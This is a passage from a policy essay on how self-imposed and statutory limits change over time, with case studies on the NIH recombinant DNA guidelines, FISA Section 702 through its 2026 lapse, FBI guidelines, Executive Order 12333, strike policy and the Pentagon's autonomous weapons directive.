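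*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) recounts that 150 scientists then met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and proposed matching the precautions for each experiment to its presumed risk. *Physical containment* uses barriers and laboratory procedures to keep organisms in, and *biological containment* relies on organisms that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

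The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funded most of the affected research, turned these ideas into guidelines. Fredrickson, its director at the time, later described the NIH's advisory committee in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure", meaning that its members voted on how dangerous the experiments might be because they had little evidence to go on.

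The NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. They were binding only on research it supported, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. Fredrickson thought that within six months they clearly needed revision, yet they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. The NIH had not included a procedure for revising them, and every proposed change attracted lawyers, environmental groups and members of Congress. So a rule can be hard to loosen even when its author is free to change it, if enough people are watching.

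Once the first revision was complete, the others followed quickly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Exempts many experiments, lowers containment for others and adds a procedure for future revisions |
| January 1980 | Lowers physical containment for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory bacterium that about 80% of studies used |
| November 1980 | Lowers physical containment again and changes what researchers must report |
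| July 1981 | Exempts research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Keeps the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and requires prior review of certain experiments |

Much of the evidence for these changes concerned the K-12 strain, which experts on infectious disease thought it improbable that anyone could turn into an epidemic pathogen. In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought together old and new information about the bacteria that researchers used. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote the first guidelines had not consulted experts on infections enough, and that those experts could probably have told them much of it in 1975. By 1982, according to Johnson, many people believed that the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated.

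The critics included local activists, environmentalists and people who thought it wrong to alter the order of nature at all, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued in 1977 to halt the research. In another lawsuit, a judge refused in March 1978 to block an experiment that would help to measure the risk. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them.

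Fredrickson was hardly neutral, calling some of the critics "dissidents" and complaining that they wanted to exact a "tax in procedure". Still, the critics won real concessions. The government held public hearings, considered 170 letters and added fourteen members to the advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists.

The committee also loosened the rules less than some scientists wanted. In April 1981 it discussed a proposal by two researchers, Allen Campbell and David Baltimore, to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. It published a modified version of the proposal that December. But in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for an alternative from Susan Gottesman, the head of its working group. Her version kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

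### A self-set limit that became a law

In June 1982 the same committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it reasoned that a 1972 international convention already covered this. The United States had set a limit for itself before that convention.

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. This was only presidential policy, which he or a later president could revoke. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, made giving up the weapons an obligation to other countries. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which President George H. W. Bush signed in 1990, then made it a crime to develop or possess biological agents for use as weapons, and only Congress could repeal that law.

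The government could accept this because it gave up little. The United States had nuclear weapons, so it did not need biological ones to deter an attack. Biological weapons are also hard to use in war, because disease can spread unpredictably and infect an army's own soldiers. Nixon kept the defensive research. The United States also stood to gain if other countries gave up a weapon that was much cheaper to build than a nuclear bomb. The government had abandoned its own weapons programme long before Congress passed the statute, so the threat of prison applied mainly to other people.

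The limit was not always effective. In 1975 the Church Committee found that the CIA had kept a store of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's policy, which he had extended to toxins in 1970. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, which was easier because the convention had no inspections.

The biological weapons case shows that a self-set limit can become stricter, but it did so under favourable conditions. Nixon gave up almost nothing by keeping his promise, so he had little reason to break it or resist strengthening it, unlike a developer that would have to pause a profitable model.

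### Telling correction from erosion

The DNA guidelines show that a series of loosenings can be reasonable, but any organisation that loosens a rule can claim to be correcting a mistake. A loosening is more likely to be a correction if it meets four conditions:

1. New evidence about the danger came before the change.
2. The organisation published its reasons.
3. The same process also tightens rules.
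4. Somebody outside the organisation could object before the change took effect.

If the evidence for a change arrives only after the change, the organisation probably wanted it for another reason. Publishing the reasons lets other people check the evidence. A process that has also tightened rules, as the FBI's did when it reformed its search tools, is more likely to respond to bad news as well as good. Outsiders may raise objections that insiders overlook or would rather not hear.

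The DNA guidelines only partly meet the condition about evidence. The Falmouth workshop took place well before the December 1978 revision, but the NIH did not propose its plan for a risk-assessment programme until April 1979, after it had relaxed the guidelines once. The July 1981 exemption for K-12 followed a letter from representatives of the local safety committees that had to apply the rules, and Johnson does not mention a new experiment behind it.

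The NIH did very well at making its rule-making public. It printed proposed revisions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and published the record of the debate up to 1978 in four volumes. These came to more than 4,000 pages and went to about 600 public libraries.

Outsiders also had many chances to object. From December 1978, the NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before the committee met to discuss it in public. Critics could delay a change and alter the procedure, but the NIH director still made the final decision.

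The record on tightening is the weakest part of this case. Between 1978 and 1981, each complete new edition of the guidelines lowered the containment requirements. The tightenings mostly concerned procedure, such as the public notice and the wider membership of the committee. The guidelines did later cover a new kind of research, the transfer of genes into human subjects, and NIH (1996) described how it would oversee these experiments. This at least suggests the process could take on new risks as well as drop old ones. On the whole, the relaxations look more like correction than erosion, mainly because so much of the argument took place in public.

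The condition about tightening can be unfair to people who were careful at the start. Officials who restrict ten experiments and find that nine are harmless have nothing to tighten. A fairer test would be how an organisation responded when it learned that something was more dangerous than it had thought. But some organisations have never learned such a thing, and nobody can tell how they would respond.

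It also matters who judges the evidence. Many of the scientists who judged the risks of recombinant DNA had an interest in doing the experiments. Commercial pressure was also growing. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that people could patent life forms they had genetically engineered, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines again that November and the following July. The evidence and financial interests both favoured loosening, so the test cannot show which had more influence.

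The evidence has to be about the danger. Otherwise the condition is too easy to meet, because an organisation can nearly always find new evidence of some kind. For example, competitors' progress was among Anthropic's reasons for revising its safety framework in 2026. Such evidence might justify the change, but it would not show that the danger was smaller than people thought when they wrote the old rule.

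Secret programmes will nearly always fail the conditions about publication and outside objection, even when loosening their rules is sensible. The chance to object may also achieve little unless the law supports it. The DNA critics could sue because a federal environmental statute required agencies to study the effects of their major actions. Without a law like that, an organisation can invite comments and then ignore them.

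The test also assesses how an organisation made a change, but a careful process can still reach the wrong answer. The DNA relaxations look right today partly because no known epidemic has come from a recombinant bacterium in the fifty years since Asilomar. The people who made the decisions between 1978 and 1982 did not know it would turn out this way.

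## How limits written in statute have fared

An agency cannot amend a statute by itself, so a limit in a statute should be harder to loosen than one in a guideline or an internal policy. American law on foreign intelligence surveillance is a good test of this. Congress has changed it repeatedly since 1978, both tightening and loosening its limits, and for several years the executive branch bypassed the law instead of asking Congress to change it.

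### From an order for each target to one approval a year

The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts the Church Committee's finding that the executive branch had consistently spied on people inside the United States without warrants because of their political views. Congress responded in 1978 with FISA, which required the government to get a separate court order for each target whose communications it wanted to monitor inside the United States for foreign intelligence. To get an order, the government had to show the FISA Court *probable cause*, meaning good reason based on evidence, to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

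Congress loosened the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. FISA had required officials to certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance. The Patriot Act changed this to "a significant purpose", which made FISA easier to use when officials also wanted evidence for a prosecution. Investigators had been able to use FISA to get records from only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let them demand "any tangible things" for terrorism and espionage investigations, though Congress gave this power an expiry date.

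President George W. Bush also started a surveillance programme outside FISA after the September 11 attacks. Intelligence agencies collected communications in bulk, looking for those with at least one party abroad and one whom the government reasonably believed to be affiliated with a terrorist organisation. The administration considered FISA's procedures too burdensome and claimed authority under other legal theories. The programme became public only in 2005, so for about four years the government operated without the court orders that FISA required. By relying on these theories and on secrecy, the administration avoided the public vote needed to amend FISA.

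After the disclosure, the administration asked the FISA Court to approve the surveillance. In January 2007 the court let the government decide for itself whether there was probable cause to link someone on a call to Al Qaeda or an affiliated group. When the government sought a renewal in May, the court took over that decision, so the government needed its approval for each target. The administration told Congress that individual orders took "considerable resources" and created an "intelligence gap".

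In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the Attorney General authorize collection from people abroad for up to a year. The FISA Court had to accept the government's procedures for avoiding purely domestic messages unless the government's judgment was "clearly erroneous". The Act expired in February 2008, and in July Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which contained Section 702. The new Act gave the court a stronger role and required the government to get an individual order to target an American abroad. But it kept the main loosening of the rules, which let the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without an order for each target. Congress had publicly legalized, with added conditions, a version of what the President had begun without its approval.

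### Later changes went both ways

The NSA used a secret interpretation of Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013. In 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215 and required the government to request records using a specific term, such as a phone number. Section 215's expanded powers expired in March 2020 because Congress had not agreed on a renewal. The Senate took up a bill to restore them that May, but the bill never became law. The narrower wording from before the Patriot Act came back into force, except for investigations already begun and offences already committed.

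When Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018, it restricted the FBI's queries and the collection of messages that mention a target but are not to or from one, such as an email between two Americans that contains a target's phone number. Agencies could normally restart this collection only with the FISA Court's approval and after giving congressional committees 30 days to review their plan. In 2024 Congress removed that option. The limit on this collection lasted and then became stricter, which counts against the ratchet theory.

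The 2024 Act was mixed. Before it, the government could demand help from communications companies that had access to people's messages. The Act extended this to any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store messages. On a literal reading, that could include a business that only looks after an office's internet router. Congress had to exempt homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities, which suggests how broad the wording is. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on surveillance, told senators that the change covered "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The Act also required agencies to make it possible to check all foreigners travelling to the United States against Section 702 data.

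The same Act made the FBI's search rules stricter. Besides requiring approval for queries about Americans, it normally requires the FBI's Deputy Director to approve searches for politicians and journalists, and an attorney to approve searches for religious organisations. Employees who break the query rules, even unintentionally, face escalating penalties. The FISA Court must usually appoint an outside adviser when it reviews the yearly procedures. House Intelligence Committee Democrats credit the Act with more than 50 reforms that strengthened Americans' civil liberties and improved the FBI's compliance.

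| Year | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | FISA requires a court order for each target | Tightening |
| 2001 | The Patriot Act widens access to records and relaxes the purpose test | Loosening |
| 2001 | The President starts a warrantless programme outside FISA | Loosening in practice, with no change to the statute |
| 2007 | The Protect America Act lets the Attorney General authorize collection from people abroad | Loosening |
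| 2008 | The FISA Amendments Act keeps most of that power but adds court review and protects Americans abroad | Mixed |
| 2015 | The USA FREEDOM Act ends bulk collection under Section 215 | Tightening |
| 2018 | The renewal of Section 702 restricts FBI queries | Tightening |
| 2020 | The expanded Section 215 expires | Tightening |
| 2024 | The renewal covers more companies and purposes but restricts FBI queries further | Mixed |
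| 2026 | Section 702 expires, though collection continues | Tightening, with a delay |

More of the changes here tightened limits than loosened them, but those that tightened them were not necessarily larger. One that loosened them replaced individual orders with a yearly approval, which let the government target hundreds of thousands of people at a time, and no later amendment has reversed it.

Since 2008, Congress has mostly tightened the rules that protect Americans, while the 2024 loosenings largely affected foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections, and companies that had not expected to receive surveillance orders. Even the warrant requirement that campaigners want would not protect foreigners, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. A legislature may be good at maintaining limits that protect its own voters but poor at maintaining those that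 protect other people.

### How a sunset clause works

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress has included one each time it has passed or renewed Section 702.

A sunset clause ends a surveillance power on a set date unless a new law renews it. People who want to keep the power must therefore win a majority in both chambers and usually the President's signature as well. If the House wants to keep the power and the Senate wants to end it, the power expires because the Senate will not pass a renewal. Without the clause, the power would continue, since the House would not pass a repeal.

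When a sunset clause applies to a limit rather than a power, those who want to keep the limit in the statute must persuade Congress to renew it. The 2024 Act requires the FBI to audit every query about an American within 180 days. Congress set this duty to end after two years, or when the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own process for auditing such queries.

The expiry dates have also given Congress regular chances to bargain. Congress has generally amended Section 702 when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Members who want stricter rules can refuse to vote for a renewal without them, as some did before the 2018 and 2024 changes. But supporters of the programme can bargain too, and the bill that contained the new limits on queries also widened the definition of a provider.

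A deadline can even help the people who want the power, if their opponents fear that voters will blame them for an attack. Congressional leaders can also attach a renewal to a bill that members feel they have to pass. Section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2023, but Congress used the yearly defence bill to extend it to 19 April 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension*, 2024). Civil liberties groups and some members objected, but members could not vote against the extension without voting against the whole defence bill.

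### The 2026 lapse

The 2024 Act set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump had opposed the programme while Joe Biden was in office, but now wanted an 18-month renewal with no changes. Republican leaders in the House also negotiated a five-year renewal with changes meant to satisfy members worried about privacy. Early on 17 April the House rejected the five-year deal, and 20 Republicans then helped to block the 18-month version (Kim, 2026, *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*). Congress instead extended the law to 30 April.

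On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal with no warrant requirement. The bill would have moved approvals to FBI attorneys and required the FBI to send the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a written justification for each query. It also provided for up to five years in prison for intentional misuse, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). House leaders had won votes by adding an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, but Senate leaders said they could not pass the combination. The next day, hours before the deadline, Congress extended the law again, this time to 12 June. The House voted 261 to 111 and the Senate agreed without a recorded vote, the Associated Press' *Congress approves short-term extension of divisive US surveillance program hours before expiration* (2026) reports.

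The Senate refused on 5 June to take up the House's longer bill. By then Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats said they would not negotiate on surveillance until Trump reversed the choice. One of them was Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and one of the programme's strongest defenders, who compared giving Pulte these powers to putting a machine gun "in the hand of a 5-year-old".

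On 11 June the House rejected another short extension of Section 702 with no changes, by 198 votes to 218. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans voted against it, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Thomas Massie, one of those Republicans, objected that the FBI could search for Americans' information without a warrant. Section 702 expired on 12 June, for the first time since Congress created it.

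The sunset clause required the programme's supporters to win a vote to renew it, and they failed. But the votes were only partly about surveillance. A dispute over digital money helped to stop the long renewal, and a dispute over a nominee helped to stop the short one. With a different nominee, Congress might well have extended the programme without adding any limits.

### How the certification blunted the deadline

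Collection continued under the March certification because a transition clause in the 2008 Act keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in effect until its own expiry date.

Some members doubted this would work. Himes said nobody had tested the theory in court. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, worried companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, recalled that communications providers had told Congress in 2024 that a certification would not be enough, according to The Washington Times (2026).

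The law gives them less reason to worry than these comments suggest. The Congressional Research Service notes that the transition clause expressly preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits, and that the FISA Court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order to comply. In a close precedent, Yahoo refused to comply with a directive after the Protect America Act expired in 2008, and the FISA Court ruled that a similar clause kept the directive in force. Congress later strengthened the clause, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, and a company that refuses a valid directive risks fines of at least $250,000 a day. Himes was right that no court had ruled on the current clause, but Yahoo's loss would discourage other companies from refusing to comply.

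Events since June fit this view. Banner and Backbone, citing an article in The Intercept, reports that the new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. Clayton was asking Congress to renew the law, so he had no obvious reason to play down the damage. He still urged Congress to act soon so that companies would not start refusing.

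The court approved the certification 87 days before Section 702 expired, which allowed collection to continue for another 278 days after that date. Because a certification can last a year, a sunset may stop collection almost immediately or nearly a year later, depending on when the court last approved the procedures. The executive branch has some influence over the timing of that approval because it decides when to apply.

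The delay also made it easier to let the statute expire, because members could vote against renewal in June without ending the programme. By 15 July, lawmakers seemed in no rush to restore the law, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). But the delay also meant that the expiry did little to restrict the agencies. A harder test will come around 17 March 2027. Without a renewal, the government would generally need an individual order for each target after that, and many of its current targets might not meet FISA's probable cause standard.

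The President might also try to replace the statute with his own order. Trump said on 12 June that he was considering one, according to California Insider's *Spy power set to lapse amid standoff over Trump's intel pick*. If a president could authorize the same surveillance alone, the sunset clause would restrict very little. Congress wrote FISA to prevent this, but the programme Bush started in 2001 shows that a president might try anyway.

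### The defence bill

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and the programme's supporters tried to renew it before the new Congress arrived in January. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill. Himes also urged Republicans to act quickly, even though his fellow Democrats would soon have more power over the terms, saying that a law passed in 2027 would be "a very different 702".

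The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations asked congressional leaders on 12 November to keep the renewal out of the bill. They argued that members would be voting on language that Congress had not fully debated. A member who wanted a warrant requirement would probably not get a separate vote on it.

Clayton, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress that any delay would endanger Americans' lives. Senator John Cornyn and Adam Klein, who directs a research centre on security law, argued that officials might not have time to get new court orders if Congress waited until the new year. Goitein disagrees, arguing that once the government applies for new certifications, the existing ones stay in force until the court rules. If she is right, Congress could restore the law early in 2027 without interrupting collection. The case for acting in December would then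 depend more on which Congress should write the terms than on the risk of a gap in intelligence.

As of 26 October, neither chamber's version of the defence bill included Section 702, and by 18 November negotiators had not settled whether to include it. In early December they were still working on the final text. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and they were considering combining the defence and funding bills, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Some key lawmakers feared that the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades. On 4 December 2026, Section 702 was still expired, collection was continuing, and Congress had not decided whether to renew the section.

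### Data the government can buy

A statute can also lose effect without any vote or court ruling. FISA mainly restricts the government when it intercepts messages or forces a company to hand over information. It does not generally stop an agency from buying information that a company is willing to sell.

A weather app may record where a phone goes and sell the data to a *data broker*, a company that collects and resells personal information. An agency that buys the data can learn about a person's movements without asking a court. Companies sold little information of this kind in 1978, when hardly anybody carried a device that could record their movements. The market's growth since then has caused drift, because the same statutory limits now cover a smaller share of what the government can learn.

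The Supreme Court closed part of the gap in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had used court orders that did not require probable cause to make phone companies hand over records of where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been. The Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get seven days or more of such records. It called its decision narrow and said it was not considering collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security. Because the case was about records that the government had forced companies to produce, an agency can also argue that *Carpenter* does not apply when a broker sells it similar data voluntarily.

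Critics reply that people lose just as much privacy when the government pays for the information. The groups that wrote to Congress in November wanted a ban on such purchases as well as a warrant requirement for queries. Otherwise, an agency that could not get a warrant to read someone's messages might still be able to buy a record of where that person had been. Thomas Massie has proposed requiring probable cause before federal law enforcement can access Americans' private digital data, but his bill has been in the House Judiciary Committee since 23 April, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*.

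The difficulty of passing a statute works against privacy when agencies buy data. An agency can quickly start buying a new kind of data, while people who want to restrict the purchases have to get a bill through both chambers of Congress. A sunset clause on Section 702 does not directly help them, because the purchases do not depend on Section 702.

### How much a statute resists loosening

Statutes did little to slow the loosening of surveillance limits when people feared an attack. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and it passed the Protect America Act about three months after the FISA Court required individual approval. The President began the warrantless surveillance programme without waiting for Congress to change FISA.

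Congress acted more slowly in calmer times, and it also tightened rules. The expanded Section 215 is gone, and the 2024 Act strengthened a restriction from 2018. In 2026 the President and intelligence officials wanted Section 702 renewed, but they could not get a majority in time. That outcome was due more to the sunset clause than to the difficulty of passing a law, because without an expiry date the same deadlock would have left Section 702 in force.

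The strongest argument for a statute is that everyone can see when Congress amends it. Goitein was able to object to the wider definition of a provider because the wording was public, and voters can look up who supported it. But this visibility covers only changes to the text. The public did not learn of the warrantless programme until 2005, and an agency can buy data without a vote. Enforcement can also weaken while the text stays the same. In 2025 the FBI closed an office that monitored abuses of Section 702, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026).

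On this evidence, statutes expose the loosening of limits more reliably than they prevent it. They slow it when legislators disagree and nobody is panicking, but they cannot stop an executive willing to evade the law in secret. A sunset clause on the power offers stronger protection, provided that older approvals do not keep the power in force after the law expires.

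## How executive directives have changed

The American ban on assassination is a sentence in an executive order, and the rules on when the FBI may start looking into someone are in the Attorney General's guidelines. Officials can rewrite limits like these without a vote in Congress. If rules loosen because the restricted party can change them easily, executive directives should have loosened more than statutes.

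### How officials issue, amend and waive directives

An executive order usually begins as a draft in an agency or the White House. The White House budget office and the Justice Department review it, the President signs it, and the government publishes it in the Federal Register. Presidents also issue memorandums and policy directives, which bind the executive branch in much the same way but can stay secret. A president can amend or revoke any of these by signing another.

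The Attorney General can issue a guideline with only a signature, and the public has no right to comment first. The FBI guidelines of 2008 let a few of the bureau's most senior officials approve departures from them. In an emergency, agents can depart from the guidelines first and report it afterwards.

Departments issue directives more slowly. One office drafts the directive, other offices comment, and the secretary or deputy secretary signs it. The Pentagon also has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, one of its officials said at a briefing covered by the news site Breaking Defense.

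Some directives let officials waive their requirements. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the Department of Homeland Security quietly revised its AI directive in 2026 so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement, even a ban on a particular use. The department still prohibits arresting people solely because of an AI system's output, but this one official can now make exceptions. The officer must document the reasons and cannot override a law, a regulation or government-wide policy.

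Outsiders can rarely enforce these documents. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on military and intelligence uses of AI, ends with a standard clause denying anyone a right to enforce it in court. The Accardi doctrine makes agencies follow their own regulations, but a court has much less basis for enforcing a directive that gives outsiders no rights.

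### The opinion that Senator Whitehouse disclosed

In 2007 Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, spent hours in a secure room reading secret opinions about surveillance. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose legal advice the executive branch treats as authoritative, had written them. Whitehouse persuaded the government to declassify three propositions from the opinions, and he read them out in a Senate speech on 7 December as accurately as his notes allowed (Whitehouse, 2007, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*).

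One of the three propositions began, "An Executive order cannot limit a President." It held that a president who wants to depart from an order does not have to issue a new one, and continued, "Rather than violate an Executive order, the President has instead modified or waived it." The other two were that the President can determine whether his own actions are lawful under his constitutional powers, and that his legal determinations bind the Justice Department.

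Whitehouse was worried about Americans abroad. The Protect America Act, which Congress had passed that August, did not protect them from wiretapping by their own government. Only Executive Order 12333 did, by limiting such surveillance to Americans whom the Attorney General had determined to be agents of a foreign power. Whitehouse concluded that if the President could ignore the order without telling anyone, nothing in law prevented him from wiretapping Americans abroad.

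The day after the speech, Marty Lederman, a law professor who had worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, argued in *Misdirected Outrage* (2007) that Whitehouse was angry about the wrong thing. In a passage quoted in Emptywheel's blog post *Whan All Executive Orders Turn to Pixie Dust* (2007), he agreed with the office that a president may decline to follow an executive order, provided no statute requires him to. He was outraged that the President had apparently decided to ignore Executive Order 12333 in secret.

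Lederman's distinction is useful because the power to change an order need not include the power to hide the change. Whitehouse and Senator Russ Feingold later introduced a bill on this point, which never became law. According to a press release that Emptywheel reproduced, it would have required public notice whenever a president modified, revoked, waived or suspended a published order. In July 2008, Congress did address the narrower problem of surveillance of Americans abroad by requiring a court order for it.

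The opinion matters for every rule of this kind because it lets a president depart from the rule without public notice. Opponents can at least see an ordinary amendment. If a president can waive an order by not following it, the published text shows only that he has not replaced it. He can also instruct an attorney general or defence secretary to depart from a lesser document, unless a statute forbids it. The opinion does not let an FBI agent or a general ignore a rule on their own initiative, so directives can still restrict the people below the President. But any history based on published versions will omit secret departures, as it would have omitted the warrantless programme of 2001.

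### When the FBI may begin an investigation

The FBI's guidelines, like FISA, were a response to the abuses that the Church Committee investigated. Attorney General Edward Levi issued the first public guidelines for domestic security investigations in 1976, while Congress was considering a statutory charter for the FBI. Congress never passed the charter, so the Attorney General could still change the rules.

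Under Levi's guidelines, FBI agents could open a short preliminary investigation only if they had an allegation or other information that a person or group might be engaged in activities involving both force and a violation of federal law. A full investigation required "specific and articulable facts giving reason to believe" that the person or group was doing so.

Attorney General William French Smith replaced them in 1983. The FBI could now open a full domestic security investigation when "facts or circumstances reasonably indicate" that two or more people were pursuing political or social goals through violent crime. Smith's guidelines described this standard as substantially lower than probable cause. They also stated that the FBI must sometimes begin investigating before anyone has committed a crime.

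After the September 11 attacks, Attorney General John Ashcroft kept the "reasonable indication" standard for full investigations but let agents do more without meeting it. From May 2002 they could attend any public event to detect or prevent terrorism, even without a lead. Preliminary inquiries, which needed only information or an allegation that called for further checking, could also last longer.

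In 2008 Attorney General Michael Mukasey created a category called an *assessment*. Agents need an authorized purpose to open one, such as preventing terrorism, but they don't need "particular factual predication", meaning specific facts that suggest wrongdoing. During an assessment they can interview people, use informants and follow someone in public. More intrusive techniques still require a preliminary or full investigation, and agents may not investigate people solely for their speech or religion.

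Under the 1976 guidelines, an FBI agent who was curious about a political group but had heard nothing to suggest violence had no basis for opening an investigation. Under the 2002 guidelines, the agent could attend a public meeting if the purpose was to detect terrorism. Since 2008, the agent has also been able to send an informant. Neither President Obama nor President Biden restored a requirement that agents have a factual basis for this first stage of inquiry.

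### Surveillance under Executive Order 12333

FISA mainly covers surveillance inside the United States or with the help of American companies. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the rest, including most of the NSA's collection abroad. It replaced an order from President Carter that set stricter limits, especially on what the CIA could do inside the country.

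The order leaves the details to procedures that agency heads write and the Attorney General approves, and these can matter more than the order itself. The Pentagon's 1982 procedures, which also covered the NSA, treated electronic data as "collected" only once somebody had processed it into intelligible form. Under this definition, the government could hold a large store of messages without having collected them. New procedures in 2016 counted information as collected on receipt, but they also gave analysts up to five years, up from 90 days, to decide whether they could keep information about Americans.

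President Obama tightened the rules after Edward Snowden's disclosures. His Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), issued in January 2014, required agencies to protect foreigners' personal information as well as Americans'. It also allowed agencies to use communications gathered in bulk for only six purposes, such as countering terrorism and espionage. President Trump left the directive in place throughout his first term.

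Obama's own officials loosened a different rule in their last weeks in office. NSA analysts had normally removed irrelevant information about Americans before sharing what the agency intercepted under Executive Order 12333. President George W. Bush amended the order in 2008 to allow wider sharing once officials had written procedures for it. They finished the procedures in January 2017, which allowed other intelligence agencies to get the raw intercepts and do the filtering themselves. The agencies had to follow restrictions on searching and storing the material, but many more people could now see it.

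In October 2022 President Biden replaced most of PPD-28 with Executive Order 14086. It requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate to one of twelve listed objectives, and it lets foreigners file complaints, with final review by a special court inside the Justice Department. Biden was responding to a European ruling rather than an American scandal. In 2020 the European Union's highest court had struck down an agreement on data transfers because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough, and companies needed a replacement.

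A later president can revoke Executive Order 14086 as easily as any other order. But the European Commission relied on it when approving a new data-transfer agreement in 2023, so revoking it could leave thousands of companies without an easy legal way to transfer data from Europe. That makes the order more binding in practice than PPD-28 was. The President can also loosen its limits without revoking it, by adding to its list of permitted surveillance objectives, and can keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

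### Assassination and strikes outside war zones

President Gerald Ford banned "political assassination" in February 1976, after the Church Committee revealed CIA plots to kill foreign leaders. Carter strengthened the ban in 1978 by removing the word "political" and covering people who act on the government's behalf. Reagan copied Carter's version into Executive Order 12333, where it remains. None of the three orders defines assassination.

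Government lawyers have used this gap to narrow the ban. In 1989 US Army lawyer Hays Parks concluded in a memorandum that killing an enemy combatant, or a terrorist who poses an imminent threat, is not assassination. In 2011 a Justice Department white paper applied similar reasoning to an American who was a senior leader of Al Qaeda. It held that a lawful killing in self-defence is not assassination, and that a threat can be "imminent" without clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. The ban has not prevented a long campaign of drone strikes against named people, though it may still stop officials from killing a political opponent abroad.

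Obama added a more detailed limit in May 2013. His policy guidance covered strikes against terrorism suspects outside "areas of active hostilities". At the time, this included strikes in Yemen and Somalia. Officials normally had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. The target also had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

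Trump started loosening these rules in early 2017 by classing parts of Yemen and Somalia as areas of active hostilities, where the guidance did not apply. That October he replaced the guidance with rules that no longer required targets to pose an imminent threat to Americans and gave commanders more freedom in choosing them. By default, the new rules still required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, but some country plans set a lower standard for adult men.

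Biden required White House approval for these strikes when he took office in January 2021. His October 2022 policy restored most of Obama's conditions. It lasted less than two and a half years, because Trump relaxed the rules again soon after returning to office. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed a directive easing restrictions on airstrikes and commando raids.

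That September, American forces also began killing people on boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. If officials can decide by themselves where a war is taking place and who is fighting in it, they can also decide which strikes fall under a rule for strikes outside war zones.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

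In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the first American policy specifically on autonomous weapons. The Federation of American Scientists summarized the directive's definition of such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. American policy does not prohibit developing or using these weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, although news reports have sometimes described the directive as a ban.

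The directive mainly requires a review. Under the current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings requires a new review. The directive exempts autonomous cyber capabilities and supervised systems that intercept incoming attacks on bases, ships or drones.

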